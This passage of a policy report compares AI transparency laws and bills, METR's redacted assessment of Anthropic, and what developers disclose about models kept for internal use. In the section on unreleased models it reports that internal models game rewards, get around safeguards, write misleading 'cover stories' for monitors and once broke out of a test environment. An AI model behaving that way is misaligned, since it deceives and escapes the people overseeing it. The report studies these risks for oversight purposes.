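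The shortage affects each law's timetable differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the first licensed one had room for a client, so if nobody qualified, that duty would never begin. New York's A. 11636 would accept unaccredited verifiers at first and tighten the rules in 2029. Its early audits might be poor, but auditors would get practice and regulators would learn what to ask for. Waiting for licensed IVOs avoids giving weak audits official approval, but leaves only a compliance auditor to check the largest developers.

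## Who decides what an evaluator may publish

An evaluator may see a developer's most sensitive records but be unable to publish them, and the facts a developer calls proprietary are often the ones readers need to judge the risk. For example, an evaluator might conclude that a company's next model will be much better at hacking than its current one, based on the amount of computing power the company is using, a new training method and the test scores of an unreleased model. Competitors would like to know all of these, but without them everyone else has to take the evaluator's word for the conclusion.

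### Promises and negotiations in autumn 2026

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators at the leading AI companies, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). He said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them the same access as employees.

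On 18 September a coalition called the AI Evaluator Forum replied with a letter of conditions. Its members include METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, and an institute founded by Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were among dozens of signatories. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter asked for:

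- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own risk assessors
- unhindered access to the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish results
- protection from retaliation
- several evaluators at each company, with different specialities and points of view

OpenAI published its own principles four days later. One of them would give the company time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is easier to defend than a permanent redaction, because a description of a security hole is much less useful to attackers once the company has closed the hole.

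Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Reuters' sources were anonymous and the talks were continuing, so the article is better evidence of what the companies asked for than of what they got. Having employees watch could also limit what evaluators learn, since an engineer may be less willing to describe a rushed test in front of a colleague.

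Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | A team from METR | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | An agreed scope for each assessor, in a secure area on site |
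| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them | Assessors publish independently |
| What the company can still do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR has agreements with both companies, so any ban on working for two developers at once presumably applies to individual staff.

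Many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of what the company promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling a different commitment, which companies made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent evaluators.

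The agreed scope of an evaluation limits what the evaluator can publish, even before any redaction. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce reviews how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without really doing it). A narrow scope helps a small team finish in that time, but if Transluce's staff came across a worrying security practice, it might fall outside that scope.

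### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The first large test of these arrangements was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI helping with the research. If AI does more and more of the work of building its successor, models could improve faster than a company can learn to test and control them.

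METR's staff worked on the project from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR relies on donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

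The main measurement came from an index that combines many test results into one score. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth:

| Basis of the estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
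| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this figure very uncertain. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Chan and Huamani report that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. METR also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding Anthropic back.

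Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. This right sounds broader than the "narrow" redactions in Anthropic's October terms, although METR began the work two months before Anthropic announced them. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

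### What a reader can still check

The benchmark estimate is the easiest part to examine because readers can see how much it changes under different assumptions and can weigh METR's two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models are.

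Part of the estimate also depends on Anthropic's internal models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company's public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace. The internal models' scores make that explanation much less plausible. METR had access to those scores, but outside researchers cannot rerun the tests to confirm them.

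The finding about bottlenecks is much harder to check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The loss is serious because a company that has doubled its pace but is about to run short of data presents a different risk from one that faces no bottleneck. Readers know which case METR believes Anthropic is in, but they cannot judge how well the evidence supports that belief.

METR reduced the harm from redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Its agreement also let it disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing and that it mattered to the findings. They still cannot judge the redacted evidence themselves, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

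Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not have to trust an evaluator's judgement on hard scientific questions. She adds that publishing the evidence exposes evaluators who are careless or too friendly to the company. METR's benchmark estimate largely meets this standard, but its finding on bottlenecks does not.

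Access to private documents still let METR catch something that readers could not have found. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

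METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public sentence was technically true, since 1.97 is less than 2. A rule on redactions would not have caught the problem, because it was in the wording Anthropic chose to publish.

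### The developers' case for redaction

Commercial secrecy can also serve the public in this case. If the missing pages show which changes to Anthropic's research doubled its pace, publishing them could help every other developer do the same, including those with weaker safeguards. Publication also can't be undone, while a mistaken redaction can be corrected later. Anyone who worries about AI improving too fast therefore has a reason to want those pages kept private.

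The security argument is strongest for details of safeguards, because attackers could use them to get around the safeguards. Anthropic gives both reasons for not publishing everything, and says it uses evaluators because it can share information with them that it cannot make public.

Evaluators can also lose secrets by accident. An organization that works with several developers holds information about all of them and usually has a smaller security team than any of them. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used it to run up a large bill on public models. In May it detected attackers probing its systems and trying, unsuccessfully, to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

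Finally, a company that cannot redact anything may refuse to let evaluators in. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI allowed METR to test internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR gave each company a private report, and the company approved which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control. The four are competitors and are unlikely to have agreed to let METR publish whatever it saw. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions in the November assessment, but thinks they were worth accepting if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the assessment.

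These arguments justify keeping some facts from the public. They are weaker reasons for letting the developer alone decide which facts to withhold, because it also has an interest in hiding embarrassing ones. Secrecy could also leave other companies with worse safeguards. Cotra notes that companies can rarely share detailed information with competitors in private, so they learn about each other's methods for monitoring and training models mainly from what is public.

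### Three rules for redaction

Suppose an evaluator writes that a new training method doubled a model's score on hacking tasks, and that the company had tested its safeguards only on the earlier version. The developer deletes the whole passage as a trade secret. The first half does describe a valuable technique. The second half would be of little use to a competitor, but it matters to anyone the model could be used against. What the public learns depends on the rule:

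| Rule | Who decides | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| The developer decides | The developer | Possibly nothing, not even a sign that a passage is missing |
| The developer decides and explains | The developer, which must describe and justify the redaction | A note that the developer removed material on training methods to protect a trade secret |
| An official can review | The developer at first, then the official | The same note, and later perhaps the half about safeguards |

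METR has worked under something close to the first rule. Anthropic could redact any part of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The November assessment gave Anthropic no such veto, according to its new policy, yet lost most of its best evidence. The subject probably explains more of this difference than the contract does, since the earlier review relied on a single internal report, while the later one drew on data about how Anthropic builds its models. But a company with a veto could still use it to block a damaging review.

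California, New York and Illinois use the second rule for the documents that developers publish. The rule is weak because a phrase such as "trade secrets relating to training" could cover anything from one number to ten pages of unfavorable findings. METR's agreement improved on the rule by letting the evaluator, who had read the missing material, tell readers how much that material mattered. METR (2026) had done something similar in March, when it read the full version of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks and discussed the redactions in its own review.

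The third rule lets an official with no commercial interest separate the two halves of the passage. If attackers could exploit the untested safeguards, the official could let the developer withhold that half until it had finished testing them. The official needs enough technical knowledge to tell a real secret from an excuse, and enough independence to rule against a powerful company. The Massachusetts amendment would avoid some of these disputes by having evaluators publish the public version themselves, but a developer could then have no remedy if an evaluator revealed a real secret.

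### How the FRONTIER Act treats redactions

The FRONTIER Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, applies the second rule to frameworks, transparency reports and the yearly compliance audit (section 4), and the third to adequacy assessments by licensed verifiers, or IVOs (section 5). Only the very largest developers need these assessments.

| | Section 4 | Section 5 |
|---|---|---|
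| When the developer may redact | To protect listed interests, such as trade secrets and cybersecurity | Only as far as "reasonably necessary" to protect similar interests, or personal privacy |
| What the under secretary receives | An unredacted copy of each redacted publication, although the audit clauses mention only a redacted report | The unredacted assessment, directly from the IVO |
| What the US attorney general can see | The redacted audit report | The unredacted assessment and supporting materials, on request |
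| Review of disputed redactions | No procedure | A decision by the under secretary within 30 days |
| Exemption from freedom-of-information requests | None | Assessments, summaries and supporting materials |

The audit clauses in section 4 are hard to reconcile with the general clause on redactions. One audit clause requires the developer to send the under secretary a redacted copy of the audit report, and another lets the under secretary ask for access to a redacted version. The general clause requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions, which should include the audit report. On that reading, the under secretary would get the full report, and the power to ask for a redacted version would be pointless. A developer could argue that the specific audit clauses override the general one.

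Section 4 is clearer about the attorney general, who would be worse off, receiving only the redacted audit report, as in Illinois. Section 5 avoids this problem by giving the attorney general the full assessment and the evidence behind it. But it is ambiguous about state attorneys general, because one clause gives them the redacted copy, while another lets them opt in to receive the IVO's reports and doesn't mention redactions.

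The under secretary, the US attorney general and any state attorney general who had joined the scheme could challenge a redaction under section 5. The under secretary would then decide whether the redaction was reasonably necessary, reading the full assessment in private if needed. Journalists, researchers and even the IVO that wrote the report could not formally start a review, so they would have to persuade one of these officials to do it.

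A developer that redacted too much would violate section 5 and face the bill's daily penalties. The bill sets no deadline for publishing a corrected version after the developer loses a dispute, though the attorney general could ask a court to order its publication. The under secretary could write rules on redactions under sections 4 and 5, and might use that power to create a review procedure for section 4 as well.

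Neither section requires an evaluator to state how far its conclusions depend on the redacted material, though METR's agreement allowed such a statement. Requiring one would place little burden on developers, because an IVO can say that its main finding depends on redacted material without revealing what was redacted.

If section 5 had applied to METR's assessment, the public might have seen no more than it did, because information that would help rivals speed up their research could well count as a trade secret. But the under secretary would have received the full analysis of bottlenecks on the same day as Anthropic and could have checked whether the company needed to redact all of it.

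### The freedom-of-information exemption

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone, including a developer's competitors, request a federal agency's records and sue if the agency refuses. The act already protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but agencies and courts have to apply that protection to each record, so a developer cannot be certain of the result. If unredacted assessments were open to such requests, developers would have a strong reason to keep sensitive facts out of the documents they give an IVO. Section 5's exemption therefore limits public access so that officials can see everything.

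The exemption also removes a check on the government by preventing lawsuits like the one Protect Democracy brought over the White House framework. Under section 5, a newspaper that suspected a developer of hiding a safety failure could not use the act to get a judge to order the assessment's release. The under secretary's review and independence would therefore become much more important.

The exemption covers whole documents, including passages that contain no secrets, such as one in which an IVO might record that a developer kept it waiting five weeks for access to a model. A narrower clause could protect only the passages that meet the bill's test for redaction and leave a court free to order the release of the rest. Developers would lose some certainty but keep their protection for trade secrets and security details.

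Section 4 has the opposite problem because it would require developers to send the under secretary unredacted copies of their frameworks and transparency reports with only the act's general protections. A cautious company might therefore write a vaguer framework, which would make the compliance audit less useful.

Congress could still demand the full documents, because the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions do not apply to Congress. Mowshowitz urges it to subpoena Anthropic for the complete METR assessment. Legislators could read the missing analysis in closed session while deciding what the law should require, without revealing Anthropic's training methods to its competitors.

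## Models used inside the company and never released

Most transparency duties begin when a developer lets outsiders use a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and requires a transparency report by the day of deployment. A company that keeps its strongest model for its own staff therefore never has to publish a transparency report for that model. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act define deployment in almost the same way.

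*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces this approach to product law, which assumes that a company develops a product before selling it and that the danger comes from customers' use. But a company may use an AI model before selling it, to write software, run experiments or generate training data for the model's successor. Staff often use versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. They may also let the model change the company's code or start training runs, which no customer could do.

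Releasing a model also exposes it to scrutiny, because users complain about it, researchers test it and competitors study it. Officials usually learn about an internal model only from its developer or from an employee. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where US government inspectors work on site, and with drug trials, where the regulator sees the protocol before testing starts.

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release, and that Anthropic's staff used several unfinished versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during its training. The public eventually received a report on each of these models, but it may never receive one on a model that stays inside the company.

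### Unreleased models in late 2026

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article of 24 November. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

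Insiders describe two problems. First, developers improve models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models find more ways to earn the reward by cheating, including by getting around safeguards. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced internal models sometimes omit their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

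Some capabilities of unreleased models are already public. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years, and an OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Unreleased models also carried out the July attack on Hugging Face.

Mills's anonymous sources do not make clear whether the models defeated safeguards in everyday use or only in tests designed to be hard, and outsiders have little means of finding out. The companies announced the mathematical results themselves, but the public learned about the wider difficulty of controlling the models from anonymous employees.

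An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic's responsibility covers its own use of models. Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold back, and pointed to a delay in training a recent model.

Staff at both companies are also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. One idea is to keep the model in-house and sell products for science or business. Under the US definitions, whether the company has deployed the model would depend on the product. If customers' requests run on the frontier model, the company has probably made it available to them and owes a report. If the company sells only something the model produced, such as the design of a drug, it probably has not deployed the model.

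### What each law or bill requires

Several laws and bills cover internal use, but few would give the public much information. The table includes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025 that would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI systems.

| Law or bill | Duty for a model the developer never releases | Who gets the information |
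|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months | State officials |
| FRONTIER Act | Similar summaries, plus an independent assessment at least every six months for the largest developers | Federal officials; the public gets a redacted assessment |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents, if the Act covers the model | The Commission's AI Office |
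| CLEAR Act | A notice of the registered works in the training data, 30 days before commercial use | The public |
| Massachusetts amendment | A risk report at least every 180 days, if the model is substantially more capable than the released ones | The public |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Code, training data and weights, on request | Department of Energy |

Under SB 53, a large developer's public framework must address the risk that an internal model gets around oversight. It must also address the company's review of its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally. The law does not define "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results.

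The developer can change the three-month schedule for its internal-use summaries to another reasonable one by notifying the Office of Emergency Services in writing. Kwon and Casper point out that the state receives summaries instead of the underlying test results and has no procedure for checking them. SB 53 expressly allows the office to share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that clause does not cover the summaries. The office's annual public report also covers only incidents, so Californians may never see even anonymized information from the summaries.

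The FRONTIER Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, is stricter in several ways. A developer could change the three-month schedule only with the under secretary's agreement. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, so a developer would have 72 hours to report a breakout like the one in July. The licensed verifiers would have to assess internal use as well as released models. The largest developers would have to publish those assessments with redactions, which is the bill's main way of informing the public about unreleased models.

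The bill's definition of a "substantial modification" covers only a significant change in how a developer deploys a model. Letting an internal model start its own training runs could greatly increase the danger without meeting that definition. A verifier might still catch the change at the largest companies, but smaller frontier developers would not have a verifier.

The FRONTIER Act would also let a developer delay publishing a transparency report if it supplied the model under confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security. The under secretary would receive the report by the time the confidential deployment began, and the public would get it once the developer first supplied the model without such obligations. An intelligence agency, for example, might not want its adversaries to know which model it uses. But the clause has no time limit and does not restrict who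 the customers can be, so a company could supply a model to fifty banks under security agreements for years without the public seeing a report. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos when it offered the model only to selected partners, but a company in a similar position might be able to wait under this clause.

After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and pushed for a committee session on the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

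The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let officials obtain far more detail, but they would first have to know which companies to ask. The bill would ban deploying a system that breaks its rules, but only once the system left the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper warn that a company could use a powerful system internally for years, in breach of the bill, without anyone noticing. New York reduces this problem by requiring large developers to register, although the register identifies only the companies and not their models.

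### Does the EU's AI Act apply?

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must assess a model's risks throughout its development if they plan to release it in the EU. Whether the AI Act covers a model that a company never releases is an open question. Pistillo sets out the case that it does. The Act applies to a provider that puts an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, a model built into such a system counts as on the market.

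There are also arguments for the opposite view. The same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Act also exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this exemption should not cover a model that helps build commercial products, but no court has ruled on this. A company could also let its staff in California use a model while denying it to staff in Dublin, and it is unclear what "in the Union" would mean in that case.

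Even if the Act applies, the code requires a detailed report on a model only when the developer places it on the market. For a purely internal model, officials would mainly see the developer's general framework and any reports of serious incidents, which might not tell them what the model can do.

### The CLEAR Act's notice

The CLEAR Act would require a company to file a notice before using a model commercially, even in its own business, so the notice would come earlier than most of the other disclosures. A filing in the act's public database could reveal that an unreleased model exists, but not what it can do. The U.S. Senate text does not define commercial use. A model that answers a company's customer emails would surely qualify, but a developer could argue that one running safety experiments does not.

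### A list of questions for developers

A paper for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, tries to specify what developers should disclose. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, cover any model that does "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's research or its core systems. That includes models the public can also use, because the company's own copy may have more access and fewer safeguards. Their questions fall into four categories:

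| Category | Examples of what to disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research and coding; differences from public models; the share of the company's internal computing for running models that goes to these ones |
| Use | The model's tasks; whether it works unsupervised for minutes, hours or days; the share of changes to the training process that human experts review |
| Safeguards | Monitoring and other controls; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour |
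| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; how staff report incidents; how often the company reviews its rules |

Charnock and colleagues propose starting with four disclosures they consider useful and not too burdensome. A developer would disclose which worrying behaviours it monitors and how it plans to respond, how its internal models differ in ability from its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and how much of the work on its training process is reviewed by human experts.

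Developers would publish a general report, redacted where necessary, and give regulators and trusted evaluators a more detailed one in confidence. They would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. If little had changed, they could mostly confirm the previous report. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report to a section in a system card, because developers normally publish system cards only when they release a model.

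The questions about numbers are the most valuable. A company can call its oversight "appropriate" whatever it does, but if it writes that experts review 15% of the changes to its training process, an employee or evaluator can show if the figure is wrong. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would still struggle to check most answers, but argue that developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. That seems optimistic, since a false statement about an internal model leaves few traces outside the company. Their own example shows the value of inspection. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found specific new weaknesses.

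### Rivals, attackers and an uninformed public

Developers have good reasons to keep some of these answers private. If they disclosed a rise in the computing power they devote to internal models, competitors would learn about their research strategy and might speed up their own automated research. A description of the monitoring system could help human attackers, or a model with harmful goals, evade it. Announcing that a model is unusually good at hacking also shows thieves which model is worth stealing. And a company that must publish the problems it finds may search for them less thoroughly.

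When companies keep models secret, everyone else judges AI by the products on sale. A hospital might plan its computer security around what public models can do, even though a much stronger model already exists and other developers may soon match it. Legislators could make the same mistake. Internal models also affect how soon stronger public ones arrive. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, and a company that works that much faster may give the public less time to prepare for its next model.

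Most arguments for secrecy concern details, and do not justify hiding the fact that a company uses a model substantially better at hacking or research than anything it sells. Developers already reveal such facts when it suits them, since announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows every competitor roughly what the model can do. For more sensitive facts, Charnock and colleagues suggest delaying publication or giving rounded figures. Even a vague statement could encourage rivals to move faster, but so can rumours and leaks, which are less accurate.

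### One model and eight possible triggers

If release is the wrong moment for a disclosure duty to begin, lawmakers have to choose another. Suppose a large developer starts training a model in week 0 and never releases it:

- In week 4, twenty engineers begin using an unfinished version to write code.
- In week 8, the company finishes training.
- In week 15, the model takes control of a test network without human help, which crosses the company's own threshold for dangerous hacking ability.
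- In week 18, all staff get access, and the company lets the model start training runs.
- In week 23, the model breaks out of a test environment and reaches other company servers. Nobody is hurt.

| Trigger | When the duty begins | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Week 0 | Nobody yet knows what the model can do |
| First internal use | Week 4 | The law must separate use from brief experiments |
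| End of training | Week 8 | Engineers have already used the model for four weeks, and the company may resume training |
| Every three months | Weeks 13 and 26 | The hacking result waits 11 weeks |
| Capability threshold | Week 15 | The developer chooses the threshold and when to test |
| Extensive internal use | Week 18 | Nobody has defined "extensive" |
| Incident | Week 23 | The harm may already have happened |
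| Release | Never | The public gets no report |

Under SB 53, California would receive confidential summaries around weeks 13 and 26. Crossing the threshold in week 15 would not by itself require a report, and the breakout would count as an incident only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to report the breakout within 72 hours if it amounted to a loss of control. If writing the company's code counts as commercial use, the CLEAR Act's notice would be due 30 days before the engineers first use the model. That is two days before training starts, when the company may not have settled on its data.

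A capability threshold best matches the danger, but it works only if the developer tests at the right time. This is difficult with internal models because staff can adjust them daily and split them into several versions. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and changes a little every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change seemed large enough to report. Testing on a fixed schedule catches such gradual changes, but can be months late in catching a sudden one.

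First internal use is the best starting point because the model then begins to affect the company's code and systems. A law could require the developer to test for dangerous capabilities beforehand and send officials a short confidential report, with updates every 90 days and after any significant change. It could exempt experiments in which the model has no access to the company's real systems. In the example, the company would have to test the model's hacking ability before week 4 instead of in week 15. The unfinished version might score lower, so the developer would need to repeat the test as training continued. A public summary could follow after a short delay, once the company had fixed any weakness that attackers could exploit.

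## Whether required disclosure changes what is known

Sceptics of disclosure laws expect companies to publish vague documents and carry on as before, while supporters expect published promises to let employees, journalists and prosecutors check whether companies keep them. The first year of California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, offers some evidence for both views.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings expects SB 53's yearly framework reviews, quarterly summaries and incident reports to form a "continuous feedback loop" between companies and regulators. This "trust but verify" approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047.

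Sceptics doubt that anyone will verify the disclosures. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, leaving this to reporters, whistleblowers and an attorney general who suspects a violation. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions", and Newsom himself said the law "does a little, not enough".

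### What the frameworks promised before the law

Twelve developers published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where leading AI companies promised to write them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published each of the 780 scores with the passages behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

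Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that had copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion:

| Subject | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, and who checks them) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
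| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

How far companies could raise their scores matters more than how low the scores are. A company could score three times the median by making only promises that its competitors had already made, so much of the shortfall is not due to the difficulty of the science.

Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. A regulator would struggle to show that a company had broken such a promise. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. Seven companies gave internal auditors no role.

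The overall percentages depend heavily on the standard used. One of the scorers, Siméon Campos, had also helped write that standard, and meeting it would require a young industry to match others with decades of experience. The scores also measure whether a company has made a commitment in writing, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. Because the study appeared in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, it can serve as a baseline but can't show the law's effect. Scoring the same companies again with the same criteria would show whether their promises have become more specific.

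### Changes that companies leave out of their announcements

A company can also revise its promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traces 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive public versions of the same twelve developers' frameworks. It counts a change as material if the change alters, for example, what a commitment covers, what triggers it, how strictly it binds the company or what follows from a test result.

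Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about each material change. Some accounts identified the change and its direction. Others mentioned the subject without explaining what had changed, which Zhu called a partial announcement. The study therefore gives two rates:

- strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes = 64%
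- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes = 30%

Out of 100 material changes, then, a reader would properly learn about 36, get a hint of 34 and hear nothing about 30.

Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. On the strict measure, companies did not mention 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. If staff were only forgetting to include changes in the changelog, they should omit both kinds at similar rates. The gap fits better with an older finding that some organizations' formal accounts of themselves are tidier than their practice.

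An AI system did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually. The AI system produced largely the same codes when it was run again, but no second person coded the texts, so the exact percentages may be somewhat inaccurate.

SB 53 would not have prevented most of these omissions. The law requires a justification, but a company can give it in general terms without listing the commitments it has weakened. Zhu proposes requiring a list of changes. Anthropic already publishes a marked-up copy of each revision to its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so such a requirement cannot be very burdensome.

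### SB 53's first year

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document for the new legal duties and kept their older voluntary policies alongside it. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Anthropic's document itemizes the changes across four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. However, Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier texts, so outsiders cannot check the listed changes against them.

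Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that Anthropic's legal document is much thinner than its voluntary one, and that the legal document defines risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and campaigns for stricter rules. If this description is right, it supports the prediction that companies will promise less when breaking a promise can cost them money.

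Anthropic's voluntary policy became weaker, but not necessarily because of SB 53. In February 2026 the company dropped the policy's central commitment, which was to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, blamed competitors who were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities.

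The Midas Project has also compared companies' promises with what they publish about new models. These are its main complaints from 2026:

| Model | Promise | Alleged lapse | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
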